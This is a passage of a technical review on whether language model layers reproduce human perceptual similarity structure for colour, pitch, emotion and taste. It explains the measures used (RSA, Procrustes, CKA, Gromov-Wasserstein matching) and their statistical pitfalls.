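# Human perceptual structure in the layers of language models: colour, pitch, emotion and taste

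## What is a perceptual space, and where in a language model could one be found?

A perceptual space is a map in which each point represents a stimulus, such as a colour or a musical tone, and the distance between two points represents how different the stimuli seem to people. Psychologists build these maps from similarity judgements. In well-known examples, colours form a ring, and tones form a line or a helix.

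Large language models learn mostly from text, by predicting the next piece of it. While a model processes a prompt, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text and revises that list at each layer. The distance between two colour codes can therefore be measured inside the model too, and a researcher can compare the model's table of distances with the human one at every layer. Two preprints make this comparison. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) covers colour, pitch, emotion and taste, and *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) covers colour names in many languages. Both report that the match is usually best somewhere before the last layers and then weakens. Judging that claim requires knowing what the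 human maps are based on and exactly what in the model is compared with them.

### The colour ring

The psychologist Gösta Ekman published the classic data in 1954. He used 14 colours with wavelengths from 434 nanometres (violet) to 674 (red), and 31 people rated the similarity of all 91 pairs. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistics language R, the scale ran from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical). Averaging each pair's ratings and dividing by 4 gives a similarity between 0 and 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives a dissimilarity. The result is a dissimilarity matrix, a table showing how different the items in each pair are.

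*Multidimensional Scaling* (Groenen and van de Velden, 2004) reprints the whole table, and the column for violet is enough to show that the colours form a ring. Violet differs by .14 from its neighbour at 445 nanometres, by .82 from the green at 490 and by .98 from the yellow at 584. The difference then falls to .93 at 600, .88 at 628 and .84 for the red at the far end of the spectrum, whereas it would have stayed at .98 if people judged colours by wavelength alone. A straight line cannot represent these differences, because its two ends are always farthest apart.

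Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns the table into a map by searching for positions at which the distances between points match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. A computer starts from trial positions, adds up the squared mismatches over all pairs, shifts the points to reduce the sum, and repeats the last two steps until the positions hardly change. In the two-dimensional map of Ekman's colours, the points form a circle. Only the distances in the map have meaning. Rotating or mirroring the map doesn't change them, so directions such as "up" and "left" are arbitrary.

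The idea of representing similarity as closeness goes back to Isaac Newton, but practical methods came only with computers. Roger Shepard devised an early procedure in 1962, and two years later Joseph Kruskal introduced a formal measure of the mismatch between the map and the data. Shepard's *Multidimensional Scaling, Tree-Fitting, and Clustering* (1980) reviewed what can be learned by applying such methods to similarity ratings or to records of which stimuli people confuse. Its examples included Ekman's colours, which it helped make a standard test case.

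The ring does not close, since a dissimilarity of .84 is still large. The purples that would fill the gap are mixtures of red and blue light with no single wavelength, so Ekman's set lacks them. More important for any comparison with a model, 47 of the 91 pairs have a dissimilarity of .90 or more. The ratings separate near neighbours well but barely distinguish among the rest. For example, people rated green and red about as different as blue and orange. Groenen and van de Velden found that a map in direct proportion to the ratings errs in one direction for small differences and in the other for large ones, and that these errors disappear if the map only has to preserve the order of the dissimilarities. The order is therefore probably more reliable than the exact values.

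MDS will produce a map from any table it is given, even if people's judgements don't support the geometry that the map assumes. Ennis and Zaidi (2019) point out in *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space* that researchers constantly build spaces from similarity and almost never test whether the judgements support that geometry.

### CIELAB

Ekman's table covers only 14 colours. For arbitrary colours, researchers use CIELAB, a coordinate system that the International Commission on Illumination adopted in 1976. Its axes are L\* (lightness, from black to white), a\* (green to red) and b\* (blue to yellow). Hue is the angle around the lightness axis, and the distance from that axis measures how vivid the colour is. The designers scaled the axes so that equal distances would correspond to roughly equal perceived differences. Loyola and colleagues use CIELAB distance to approximate perceived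 difference and note that a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable under controlled conditions.

CIELAB is convenient because a formula gives the distance between any two colours, so a study can use thousands of colours without asking anyone to compare them. But Ekman's ratings level off for very different colours, while CIELAB distances keep growing. CIELAB also has a separate axis for lightness, while Ekman's colours vary mainly in hue. Activations could therefore fit one reference better than the other, so scores against the two are not directly comparable.

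### Pitch: a line that may coil

Musical pitch follows the logarithm of frequency. Equal steps in pitch are equal ratios of frequency, and the usual conversion from a frequency f in hertz to a pitch p in semitones is

p = 12 log₂(f/440) + 69.

The 440-hertz tone that orchestras tune to is numbered 69. Each doubling of the frequency, or octave, adds 12. Middle C (C4), at 261.626 hertz, is 60, and C6, two octaves higher at 1,046.502 hertz, is 84.

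Musicians give the same name to tones an octave apart because they hear them as especially alike, a tendency called octave equivalence. In *Geometrical approximations to the structure of musical pitch*, Shepard (1982) argued that a straight scale accounts for the likeness of tones close together in frequency, but not for the heightened likeness at special intervals such as the octave. He proposed helical shapes instead. Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest version in *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, a study of models that generate music. Height on the helix represents pitch height, which is how high or low a tone sounds, and the angle represents pitch class, which is the note's name regardless of octave. Each semitone step goes slightly up the helix and 30 degrees around it, so a tone 12 semitones higher is directly above the first.

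How tightly the helix winds affects which notes are closest together. The F sharp halfway between C4 and C5 lies on the opposite side of the helix from both. C5 is closer to C4 than this F sharp is only if the helix's rise per turn is less than about 2.3 times its radius. A helix stretched far beyond that is hard to tell from a line.

People seem to differ in how strongly they hear tones an octave apart as equivalent. Jacoby, Undurraga and colleagues (2019), in *Universal and Non-universal Features of Musical Pitch Perception Revealed by Singing*, asked listeners in the United States and the Amazon to sing back short sequences of tones. Both groups perceived pitch on a roughly logarithmic scale, but the signs of octave equivalence varied with culture and musical expertise. Wagner, Sturdy and colleagues (2022), in *Pitch chroma information is processed in addition to pitch height information*,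 add that experimenters have had difficulty demonstrating octave equivalence at all. So a model whose tones lie along a line may still resemble a human listener, perhaps one without musical training.

The layer study of pitch uses human similarity ratings from *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), a paper mainly about the similarity ratings that GPT models give. The ratings cover 25 synthetic tones, one per semitone from C4 to C6, each with ten harmonic components. These make 300 pairs of different tones. Fifty-five people in the United States took part online, after a test to confirm that they were wearing proper headphones. Each person heard random pairs and gave about 80 ratings, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 6 (completely similar). The instructions required no musical knowledge. The average ratings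 are very stable. When the participants are split into two random halves, the averages from each half correlate at .95, after a standard correction for the smaller groups.

The preprint of the same title by Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gives a few of the values on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity is .74 for two tones 4 semitones apart, .46 for tones 9 apart and .20 for tones 15 apart. Averaged over all pairs, similarity falls with separation but jumps up at exactly 12 semitones, so these listeners did hear the octave.

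### Emotion and taste

Emotions are usually mapped on a plane, with one axis for valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and another for arousal, from calm to excited. In 1980 the psychologist James Russell proposed that emotions lie around a circle in this plane. "Afraid" and "tense" are both low in valence and high in arousal, while "satisfied" is pleasant and fairly calm. Singh and Chopra take their human baseline from ANEW, a list of English words with average ratings for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person feels), and compute dissimilarities from the three ratings. People rated words for this list and did not compare one emotion with another. The emotion baseline is therefore closer to language than the baselines for Ekman's colours and the tones, because people saw the colours and heard the tones.

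The taste data, which Marjieh and colleagues took over from an experiment that Hettinger and others published in 1999, involve no ratings either. The ten items are salt, salt substitute, MSG (the savoury seasoning), quinine, acid, sugar, artificial sweetener and three mixtures: salt with sugar, acid with sugar, quinine with sugar. The experimenters recorded how often people took one taste for another. Dividing the counts by the totals gives probabilities: p(x,y) is the share of trials on which people given x answered y. The similarity of the two is then

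s(x,y) = √[ p(x,y) · p(y,x) / ( p(x,x) · p(y,y) ) ].

The top of the fraction is the product of the two error rates, and the bottom is the product of the two rates of correct answers. Suppose people recognise sugar 80% of the time and call it sweetener 10% of the time, and recognise sweetener 50% of the time and call it sugar 40% of the time. The similarity is √(.04/.40), or about .32. If people never make one of the two mistakes, the similarity is zero.

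That last property limits the data, because any two tastes that people never confuse get a similarity of 0, however different they are. In the sample values that Marjieh and colleagues print, quinine and sugar have a similarity of .25, as do acid and sugar, while artificial sweetener and salt have .015, and quinine and artificial sweetener have exactly 0. Ten items also make only 45 pairs, so there is little data for comparing finer differences in taste.

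### What the model gets instead of a stimulus

People in these experiments saw lights, heard tones and tasted solutions, whereas the model gets a written label. The label is a frequency in hertz for pitch, a name such as "quinine" for taste, and a hex code for colour. The six digits of a hex code give the colour's red, green and blue values, two digits for each. In #9B081A, a dark red, the three pairs stand for 155, 8 and 26 on a scale from 0 to 255.

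Converting Ekman's colours into text loses some information. Marjieh and colleagues converted his wavelengths into screen colours and then into hex codes, which they call an idealisation because a monitor's light does not have a single wavelength. When they looked up the nearest common name for each of the 14 codes, the last two both came out as "red", although people had given those two colours a dissimilarity of .24. Singh and Chopra cite the same colour data but do not list the codes they used. The muted colours they print as examples, #9B081A and #73B7C3, look unlike the vivid spectral colours in the earlier prompts, such as #ff5700, so it is uncertain how their colour items correspond to Ekman's.

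### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model can process a label, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A hex code or a frequency usually becomes several tokens. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding. Loyola and colleagues count the embeddings as layer 0. In the models they examine, each embedding has between 2,048 and 3,584 entries, and 26 to 42 layers follow.

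Each layer of a transformer, the design that all these models share, does two things. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network, the MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither replaces the vector. Both add to it:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output.

The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. Researchers can read the vector at any depth. According to *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), a study of emotion in language models, standard software exposes the values after the MLP has added its output.

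The same study shows why the choice of layer matters. It gave a model identical user messages with instructions to express each of six emotions, and recorded the last token's vector. At layer 0, the points for each message coincided because the last token was the same. Separate clusters for the emotions began to appear at layer 9, after attention had carried information over from the earlier text. Singh and Chopra also read the last token, and their pitch prompt ends in "Hz" for every tone. "Hz" has the same embedding each time, so some weakness in the earliest layers follows from the set-up alone.

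### Answers, information and distances

Three questions are easy to confuse here. One, about behaviour, is whether a model rates the similarity of two colours as people do. Marjieh and colleagues tested this with GPT models. The test doesn't require examining a model's activations, and a model could match people's ratings in several ways. For instance, it could work out a rating from the digits of two hex codes even if its activations for single colours form no ring.

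Another question is whether the activations contain information about a property such as hue. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict the property from the activations. The probe can use a few directions in the activation vector and ignore the rest.

The layer studies test whether the distances between whole activation vectors follow the pattern of human similarities. A model can pass the probe test but fail this one. For example, 14 colours might form a perfect ring of radius 1 in two of a model's dimensions, while in the remaining dimensions the vectors for any two colours lie 10 apart because the colour codes contain different digits. A probe could read the hue without error, but opposite colours would be about 10.2 apart and neighbours about 10.0. The ring would account for almost none of the distance between colours, and a little noise in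 the other dimensions would scramble the order of those distances. Later layers could cause this by adding large new components to the residual stream while leaving the ring intact.

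## How is the match between a layer and human similarity data measured?

To score each layer, the researcher prompts the model, turns thousands of activations into a table of distances, and sometimes turns that table into a two-dimensional map. Each step discards information, so two studies of the same model can report different scores for reasons unrelated to colour or pitch, and data with no structure in common can get a fairly high score.

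### From prompts to a table of distances

Singh and Chopra put every item in a domain into the same short sentence. For colours, the sentence is "The description of the color given as", followed by a hex code. They record the residual stream at the last token after every layer, so a model with 32 layers yields 33 vectors per colour, including one for the embeddings.

Within one layer, every pair of colours then gets a cosine dissimilarity. For the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ it is

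d(i,j) = 1 − (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way have a dissimilarity of 0, and two at right angles have a dissimilarity of 1. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, which is convenient because activations differ in scale from layer to layer.

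Cosine dissimilarity depends partly on what the vectors have in common, and prompts that differ only in the label are likely to have a large component in common. Take two colours with the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), whose cosine dissimilarity is 1. If 10 is added to the third entry of both, the ordinary distance between them stays the same, but the cosine dissimilarity drops to about .01. Tiny dissimilarities in a layer are therefore not evidence that the model fails to distinguish the colours.

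### Which token stands for the colour?

A prompt has many tokens, but the table has one vector per prompt. Last-token reading uses the final token's vector. Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so only this vector can include information from the whole prompt. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens, and Loyola and colleagues use it for their colour names.

The two readings differ most in the earliest layers. At layer 0, "dark green" and "light green" have the same last-token vector, as do the pitch prompts that all end in "Hz", but mean pooling already gives the two colours different vectors.

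Loyola and colleagues tried both readings on up to 1,000 English colour names and scored five models with centred kernel alignment, a measure explained below. With mean pooling, the models' best layers all scored between .19 and .22. With last-token reading, the best scores were .03 for Gemma-2-2B and .04 for Mistral-7B, but .24 for Llama-3.1-8B. Loyola and colleagues suspect that the last token's position and the prompt's format affect its vector too strongly, and they advise against this reading. With either reading, all five models scored lower at the last layer than at their best layer. Singh and Chopra also use the last token, but in sentences of a different form, so these last-token results do not carry over directly. Still, differences between models in their study could come partly from the reading.

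### Correlating two tables

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the human dissimilarity matrix with the model's. It counts each pair of items once and leaves out pairs of an item with itself. Singh and Chopra use Spearman's correlation, which replaces the values with their ranks.

| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Rank | Model dissimilarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | .2 | 1 | .02 | 1 |
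| red–green | .9 | 5 | .05 | 4 |
| red–blue | .8 | 4 | .06 | 5 |
| orange–green | .7 | 3 | .04 | 3 |
| orange–blue | 1.0 | 6 | .07 | 6 |
| green–blue | .5 | 2 | .03 | 2 |

With m pairs and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σδ² / [m(m² − 1)],

where δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Only red–green and red–blue have swapped places, so Σδ² is 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/210, or .94.

The score is high even though all the model's dissimilarities lie between .02 and .07, because a rank correlation uses only their order. It would still be .94 if the dissimilarities between the four colours were a thousand times smaller, perhaps too small to affect anything the model does. Ignoring size is sensible because shared wording in the prompts shrinks cosine dissimilarities anyway, but it means that RSA cannot show how strongly a layer separates the items.

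Ties are a separate problem. Spearman's method gives the same average rank to all the pairs of tastes that people never confused. The model's side can also have ties if a researcher tests a crude rival explanation, such as one that only classes two colours as "same name" or "different name". *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, a study of vision, recommends Kendall's tau-a for such comparisons, because Spearman's correlation is more likely to favour the crude model over the true one. To calculate tau-a, researchers compare every two entries in the table and subtract the share that the two sources order differently from the share they order alike. In the example, 14 of 15 comparisons agree, so tau-a is 13/15, or .87.

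### Fitting one map onto another

Singh and Chopra's other score compares maps. For each layer, they make a flat MDS map, in which yᵢ is the position of item i. MDS minimises the sum of squared mismatches, known as the stress:

Σ (d(i,j) − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)², summed over all pairs.

They make a map from the human table in the same way.

A two-dimensional map loses any structure that needs more dimensions, and the flattening can create shapes that are not in the data. For example, four equally dissimilar items have no ring structure, but their best two-dimensional map is a square, whose corners lie on a circle. The evidence for a colour ring is therefore the order of the colours around it. As a check, Singh and Chopra also draw maps with Isomap, which measures distance along chains of near neighbours. Similar shapes from both methods are less likely to be artefacts of MDS, but both methods use the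 same cosine table, so its faults affect both.

Because the orientation of an MDS map is arbitrary, the researcher has to turn one map to fit the other. Let A and B be the two maps, each centred on the origin and scaled so that its squared coordinates add up to 1. The residual is the sum of squared distances between matching points after the best rotation or reflection R:

residual = min ‖AR − B‖² = 2 − 2S.

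Multiplying each point's coordinates in the turned map by its coordinates in the other map and adding up the products gives a total. S is the largest total that any rotation or reflection can give, which equals the sum of the singular values of AᵀB. Singh and Chopra define their Procrustes score as 1 − residual/2, which equals S for maps scaled in this way. Identical maps score 1. The score is never negative, because turning a map by 180 degrees would make a negative total positive.

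Their formula doesn't include scaling both maps to unit size, but halving the residual makes sense only with that step. Some software also stretches one map to fit the other. The residual is then 1 − S², so the similarity score, defined as one minus half the residual, becomes (1 + S²)/2, which cannot fall below .5.

### Comparing similarity matrices with CKA

Loyola and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which works on similarities instead of distances. They convert each distance D into a similarity

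k = exp(−D² / 2σ²),

with σ set to the median distance in the table. A pair at the median distance gets a similarity of .61, and a pair twice as far apart gets .14. Beyond that the values crowd towards 0, so differences among very distant pairs hardly count.

The next step is centring. From each similarity, one subtracts the average of its row and the average of its column and adds back the average of the whole table. If K and L are the centred tables for the model and for CIELAB, then

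CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is again a cosine, this time between two whole tables. Rotating a set of activations or scaling them all equally does not change it.

The simplest version, linear CKA, uses dot products of the vectors as similarities. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that it weights each direction by how much the data vary along it. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) explains that it compares every principal component of one data set (the directions of greatest variation) with every component of the other, giving little weight to those that explain little variance. A faithful colour ring in minor directions of the activations would therefore barely affect the score.

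Loyola and colleagues acknowledge that CKA can disagree with other measures and that its value depends on σ, for which they tried only the median. They therefore interpret their values only as comparisons between layers. Whether even these comparisons are reliable depends on how CKA behaves when a layer's structure is unrelated to the human data.

### The scores of unrelated data

In the four-colour example, there are 24 ways to assign the four colour names to the model's four vectors, few enough to try them all. Only the correct assignment reaches .94, so a random assignment would match this well 1 time in 24. The next best gives .77. The correlation averages exactly 0 over all 24 assignments, and the average over all possible assignments is also 0 for RSA with any number of items.

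The Procrustes score has no such natural zero. For two unrelated maps of ten points, each spread evenly in all directions, S averages about .40, and about one pair in twenty scores above .6. The average is about .33 for 14 points and .24 for 25. If the software also stretches the maps, the average for ten points is about .59. The taste data have ten items, the colour data 14 and the pitch data 25, so the same Procrustes score is weaker evidence for taste than for pitch.

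CKA is also above zero for unrelated data, by an amount that depends on the number of items and of dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for linear CKA between random tables:

P₁P₂ / √[(P₁² + (N+1)P₁)(P₂² + (N+1)P₂)],

where N is the number of items and P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of dimensions. When both numbers of dimensions far exceed N, the value approaches 1.

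The same paper shows the effect in real data. Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people who had looked at the same pictures. They then shuffled the pictures so that the paired brain and network responses no longer came from the same picture. Standard CKA was as high after the shuffle as before for MEG recordings, and only slightly lower for fMRI. A debiased version of CKA gave zero for all the shuffled data and small positive values for the correctly paired fMRI data. Much of the bias comes from the diagonal of the similarity tables, where each item is compared with itself. The correction is good but not perfect, since according to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) no unbiased estimator of CKA exists.

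In the colour study, N is 122 for the Munsell chips and 4,677 for the English colour names. To compare the two sets fairly, Loyola and colleagues repeatedly drew 122 of the English names at random. CKA at the last layer was then higher in all five models than in the test with up to 1,000 names. It was .14 instead of .07 in Llama-3.1-8B and .08 instead of .02 in Qwen2.5-7B. CKA still peaked before the last layer, but it fell less steeply after the peak. The size of a reported drop, such as "alignment drops by 80%", therefore depends partly on the number of colours.

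Chance level can also differ between layers of one model. For 122 colours, three CIELAB coordinates and 4,096 evenly used activation dimensions, the formula above gives .15. If the activations vary along only ten directions, it gives .04. A model whose later layers use fewer directions could therefore show a falling CKA profile without containing any colour structure. The formula is for linear CKA and evenly spread data, so .15 is not the chance level of Loyola and colleagues' experiment. They report that shuffled and random baselines were near zero, but this check seems to have used CIELAB coordinates in place of activations, and with three dimensions on both sides the formula gives only .02. Shuffled scores for the activations in each layer would show the actual chance levels.

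### A shuffled baseline for the best layer

Plotting any of these scores against depth gives a layer profile, and the layer with the highest score is the peak layer. Choosing that layer after seeing the scores biases the result upward, because the highest of 33 noisy scores is usually well above their average. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows this with purely random data. In its simulation, the highest CKA between two artificial models was clearly higher when the models had 128 layers than when they had 2.

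Their remedy is to shuffle and then repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layer. Applied to a colour study, it would go as follows:

1. Shuffle the colour names in the human table.
2. Score every layer against the shuffled table, with the same shuffle for all layers.
3. Keep only the highest score.
4. Repeat this K times, for instance 200 times, and count how often the shuffled maximum equals or exceeds the real one.

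The p-value is (1 + that count) / (K + 1). Gröger and colleagues also calculate a calibrated score, which is 0 when the observed value is no higher than τ, the value that only 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed. Otherwise, the score is (observed − τ) / (1 − τ). If τ is .6, an observed .8 becomes .5, and an observed .55 becomes 0.

The correction can overturn conclusions. An earlier study found that language models and vision models grow more alike as they become more capable. After calibration, the correlation between the language models' ability and linear CKA fell from .86 to .45, and the correlation with Procrustes distance fell from .89 to .39. The correlation stayed at about .85 for a measure that counts only shared nearest neighbours. This measure's chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, whatever the number of dimensions. With ten tastes and three neighbours, that is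 still .33, so small data sets remain a problem for every measure.

Singh and Chopra's appendix describes error bars but no shuffled baseline. This omission is a minor problem for their RSA scores, because chance scores are centred on zero, but it makes their Procrustes scores hard to interpret.

The shuffle test is easy to pass. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a paper on comparing models with brain data, note that correlations between dissimilarity tables tend to be positive even for very different representations, because physically similar stimuli tend to be similar in all of them. Written labels raise a similar problem. Two similar oranges, #FF5700 and #FF6A00, share most of their digits, and a layer that merely arranged labels such as "261.63 Hz" by numerical size would pass a shuffle test for pitch. Schütt and colleagues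 conclude that a model should be compared with other models. For a layer, suitable comparisons would be a table of digit overlap, distances between red-green-blue values and, for tones, the plain difference in frequency.

### Human noise and resampled items

The highest attainable score is also rarely 1, because the human data contain noise. For the tones, the average ratings from two random halves of the listeners correlated at .95 after correction. A model that exactly matched the average rating of all such listeners should therefore correlate with the measured averages at about √.95, or .97. Noise in the ratings thus explains almost none of the gap between a score of, say, .6 and 1.

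When each participant has judged all the pairs, a researcher can put upper and lower bounds on this noise ceiling more directly. The published version of *Statistical inference on representational geometries* sets the upper bound with the single table that fits all participants best, since no model can beat it. The lower bound comes from leaving out one participant at a time and testing how well the best table for the others predicts that person's judgements. A model that scores between the bounds has no detectable fault. The pitch data do not allow this method because each listener rated only about 80 of the 300 pairs. The reprinted colour table has only averages over people, so it gives no ceiling.

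Singh and Chopra use a bootstrap to estimate how much a result depends on the particular items. For example, they draw 14 colours at random with replacement from the original 14, so some occur more than once and others not at all, and then recompute both scores. They repeat this 1,000 times at each layer and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When resampling with replacement draws quinine twice, the pair quinine–quinine has zero dissimilarity for people and for every layer of every model. It counts as perfect agreement but is no evidence of a match. Schütt and colleagues leave such pairs out. Singh and Chopra do not mention doing so, and if they kept them, their RSA intervals are too high. An interval centred well above the score for the original items would be a sign of this. On average, one pair in ten is affected with ten items, and one in 14 with 14 items.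 If a layer had no relation to the human data, these pairs alone would raise the average RSA to about .27 for ten items, .20 for 14 and .12 for 25. Loyola and colleagues also resample colours with replacement, but they have 122 or more items, so fewer than 1% of the pairs are affected.

Even without this error, the intervals are rough. In simulations by Schütt and colleagues, a bootstrap over items overstated the uncertainty when there were fewer than about 40 items. Each of Singh and Chopra's domains with a known item count has fewer than that, so this problem makes the intervals conservative. Each interval also covers only one layer, whereas the claim of a late fall is about the drop from the peak layer to the last. A direct test would resample the same colours for both layers and measure how the difference varies. It would also have to choose the peak layer again in each sample, because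 the highest of about thirty noisy scores is almost always above the last one, even when there is no real fall.

### Matching colours without their names

RSA relies on the assumption that red in one table corresponds to red in the other. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*. They used ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who judged pairs of colours on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs, given as hex codes, on the same scale, and the researchers averaged five runs. For comparison, they also calculated distances between the colours from their red-green-blue values and from their CIELAB values, using a refined distance formula called CIEDE2000 for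 CIELAB.

They then removed the names and let a computer find out which colour in one table corresponds to which in the other, using only the dissimilarities. The method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for weights Γ that minimise

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ, summed over all i, j, k and l.

D and D′ are the two tables, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Γᵢₖ is the weight for pairing colour i of the first table with colour k of the second. If i is paired with k, and j with l, then i and j should be about as far apart in the first table as k and l are in the second. Any difference between those distances adds to the sum. The search easily gets stuck in a mediocre solution, so the researchers ran it 500 times with different starting points and settings and kept the solution with the lowest sum. They restored the colour names only after choosing that solution, then counted how many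 colours had their largest weight on the same colour in the other table, where guessing would get 1 in 93 right.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Spearman correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ratings | .77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB distances | .71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5's ratings | .62 | 11.8% |
| Red-green-blue distances | .60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | .57 | 7.5% |
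| Chance | 0 | 1.1% |

CIELAB's correlation with the human similarity data is slightly lower than GPT-4's and higher than GPT-3.5's. In the matching test, however, CIELAB scores near chance, while GPT-4 matches almost every colour correctly. A correlation of .7 can evidently come from agreement about broad groups, such as blues being far from yellows, even when the finer relations that would identify a single colour differ.

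The gap between 4.3% and 91.4% overstates the difference between CIELAB and GPT-4, though. Matching colours without their names depends on irregularities in how they are arranged. A perfectly even ring of 93 colours fits another such ring equally well in 186 ways, counting rotations and mirror images, and only one of these is right. If every colour were matched to its immediate neighbour, the matching rate would be zero even though the two rings agreed almost perfectly. GPT-3.5 shows a milder form of this problem, since many of its wrong matches are to similar colours. The method also compares values rather than ranks, so CIELAB is penalised where people's ratings level off, even if it has the order right. GPT-4 had an advantage because it answered on the same scale as people. Converting all the tables to ranks before matching would show how much of the gap remains.

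A high matching rate, however, is hard to get by chance, and GPT-4's is strong evidence that its ratings contain the fine structure of human judgements. This evidence covers only the ratings. Kawakita and colleagues point out that they could not tell whether GPT-4's internal vectors have the same structure, because they had no access to them. The test would suit open models, whose activations anyone can read, but with only 14 spectral colours or ten tastes, a few chance matches would be enough to make the rate look impressive.

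The middle column of the table also matters when choosing which measure of colour similarity to compare a layer with. CIELAB and judged similarity are both meant to represent how different colours look, yet they correlate at only .71 over these 93 colours. A layer that reproduced CIELAB perfectly would therefore correlate at .71 with human judgements, while a layer with no correlation with CIELAB could in principle reach √(1 − .71²), or .70. The weak match with CIELAB that Loyola and colleagues report is thus compatible with a much better match with human judgements, which Singh and Chopra use for their colours.

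## Can a model trained only on text reproduce colour and pitch similarities at all?

Early research on word vectors gave little reason to expect a model trained only on text to reproduce perceptual similarities. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2015 study in which vectors learned from text captured categories such as animacy better than attributes such as colour and size. It also cites a 2017 study which found that such vectors represent perceptual features poorly. Both studies were about the properties of things, such as whether the vector for "banana" encodes that bananas are yellow. Abdou and colleagues tested whether the vectors for colour words are related to each other as the colours are, and found a weak match. Two years later, other researchers found much stronger matches by asking GPT models to rate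 similarity, but this is a different kind of evidence because it comes from the models' answers rather than their vectors.

### Eighteen colour words in BERT

The 2021 study used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which analyse text but do not write it. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to predict hidden words, and ELECTRA to detect words that another program had replaced. Attention in these models can use information from later words as well as earlier ones.

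The colour data came from an experiment in which 51 Americans named each of 330 colour chips in their own words. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 words that people used at least 100 times, from "red" and "green" to "peach" and "aqua". They placed each word in CIELAB at the average position of the chips people gave that name.

They obtained the models' vectors for these words in three settings: the word alone, the word in random sentences from the web, and the word in template sentences such as "the skirt is red" and "I have a red skirt". The templates gave every colour word the same 366 contexts, so differences in context could not affect the comparison. For each layer, they computed Kendall's correlation between the model's similarity table and the CIELAB table. They also trained a linear probe to predict CIELAB coordinates and scored it by selectivity, which is explained below.

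For comparison, they included two simpler sources of word vectors. One uses counts of which words occur near each other more often than by chance. The other, fastText, learns one vector for each word, whatever sentence it appears in.

| Source of the vectors | Highest Kendall correlation | Mean over layers | Highest selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word alone | .16 | .01 | .75 |
| BERT, random sentences | .26 | .20 | .74 |
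| BERT, templates | .24 | .19 | .76 |
| ELECTRA, word alone | .13 | .01 | .75 |
| ELECTRA, random sentences | .25 | .19 | .75 |
| ELECTRA, templates | .23 | .16 | .78 |
| fastText | .23 | – | .72 |
| Word counts (3-word window) | .17 | – | .71 |

The highest correlation in the study, .33, came from RoBERTa when it was given only the colour word. This is weak evidence because it is the best result from many layers, and scores in this setting varied widely and averaged about zero. Abdou and colleagues suggest that the models did poorly here because they had hardly ever seen a colour word on its own.

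A Kendall correlation of .25 means that the model and CIELAB agree on the order in 62.5% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The match is real, since shuffling the colours removed it, but coarse. In both BERT and CIELAB, violet is close to purple, lavender, pink and orange and far from aqua, olive, black and grey. Within such groups, the order of the colours isn't consistently the same in BERT as in CIELAB.

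Abdou and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models encode the structure "markedly better" than simple models. That is a fair description of the comparison with word counts, but fastText, which gives each word one vector, scored .23. BERT and ELECTRA, given the words in sentences, scored at most .03 higher, so fastText already captured most of what this test detects.

### Why did the probe score so much higher?

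The probe takes a vector for each chip, rather than for each word, and predicts the chip's three CIELAB coordinates. The researchers test it on chips they left out of its training, then repeat the procedure with the chips' coordinates shuffled. Selectivity is the share of variance the probe explains with the real coordinates minus the share it explains with the shuffled ones.

The probe's scores are high partly because, unlike RSA, it can ignore most directions in the vectors. Abdou and colleagues found that about 10 dimensions explained 40% of the variance in the colours, and 30 to 40 explained 70%. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so the colour information could easily have little effect on the overall distances.

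But the way they built the chip vectors probably matters more. The vector for chip c is the average of the word vectors, weighted by how many people used each word:

vector for c = Σ p(w|c) · v(w), summed over the words w.

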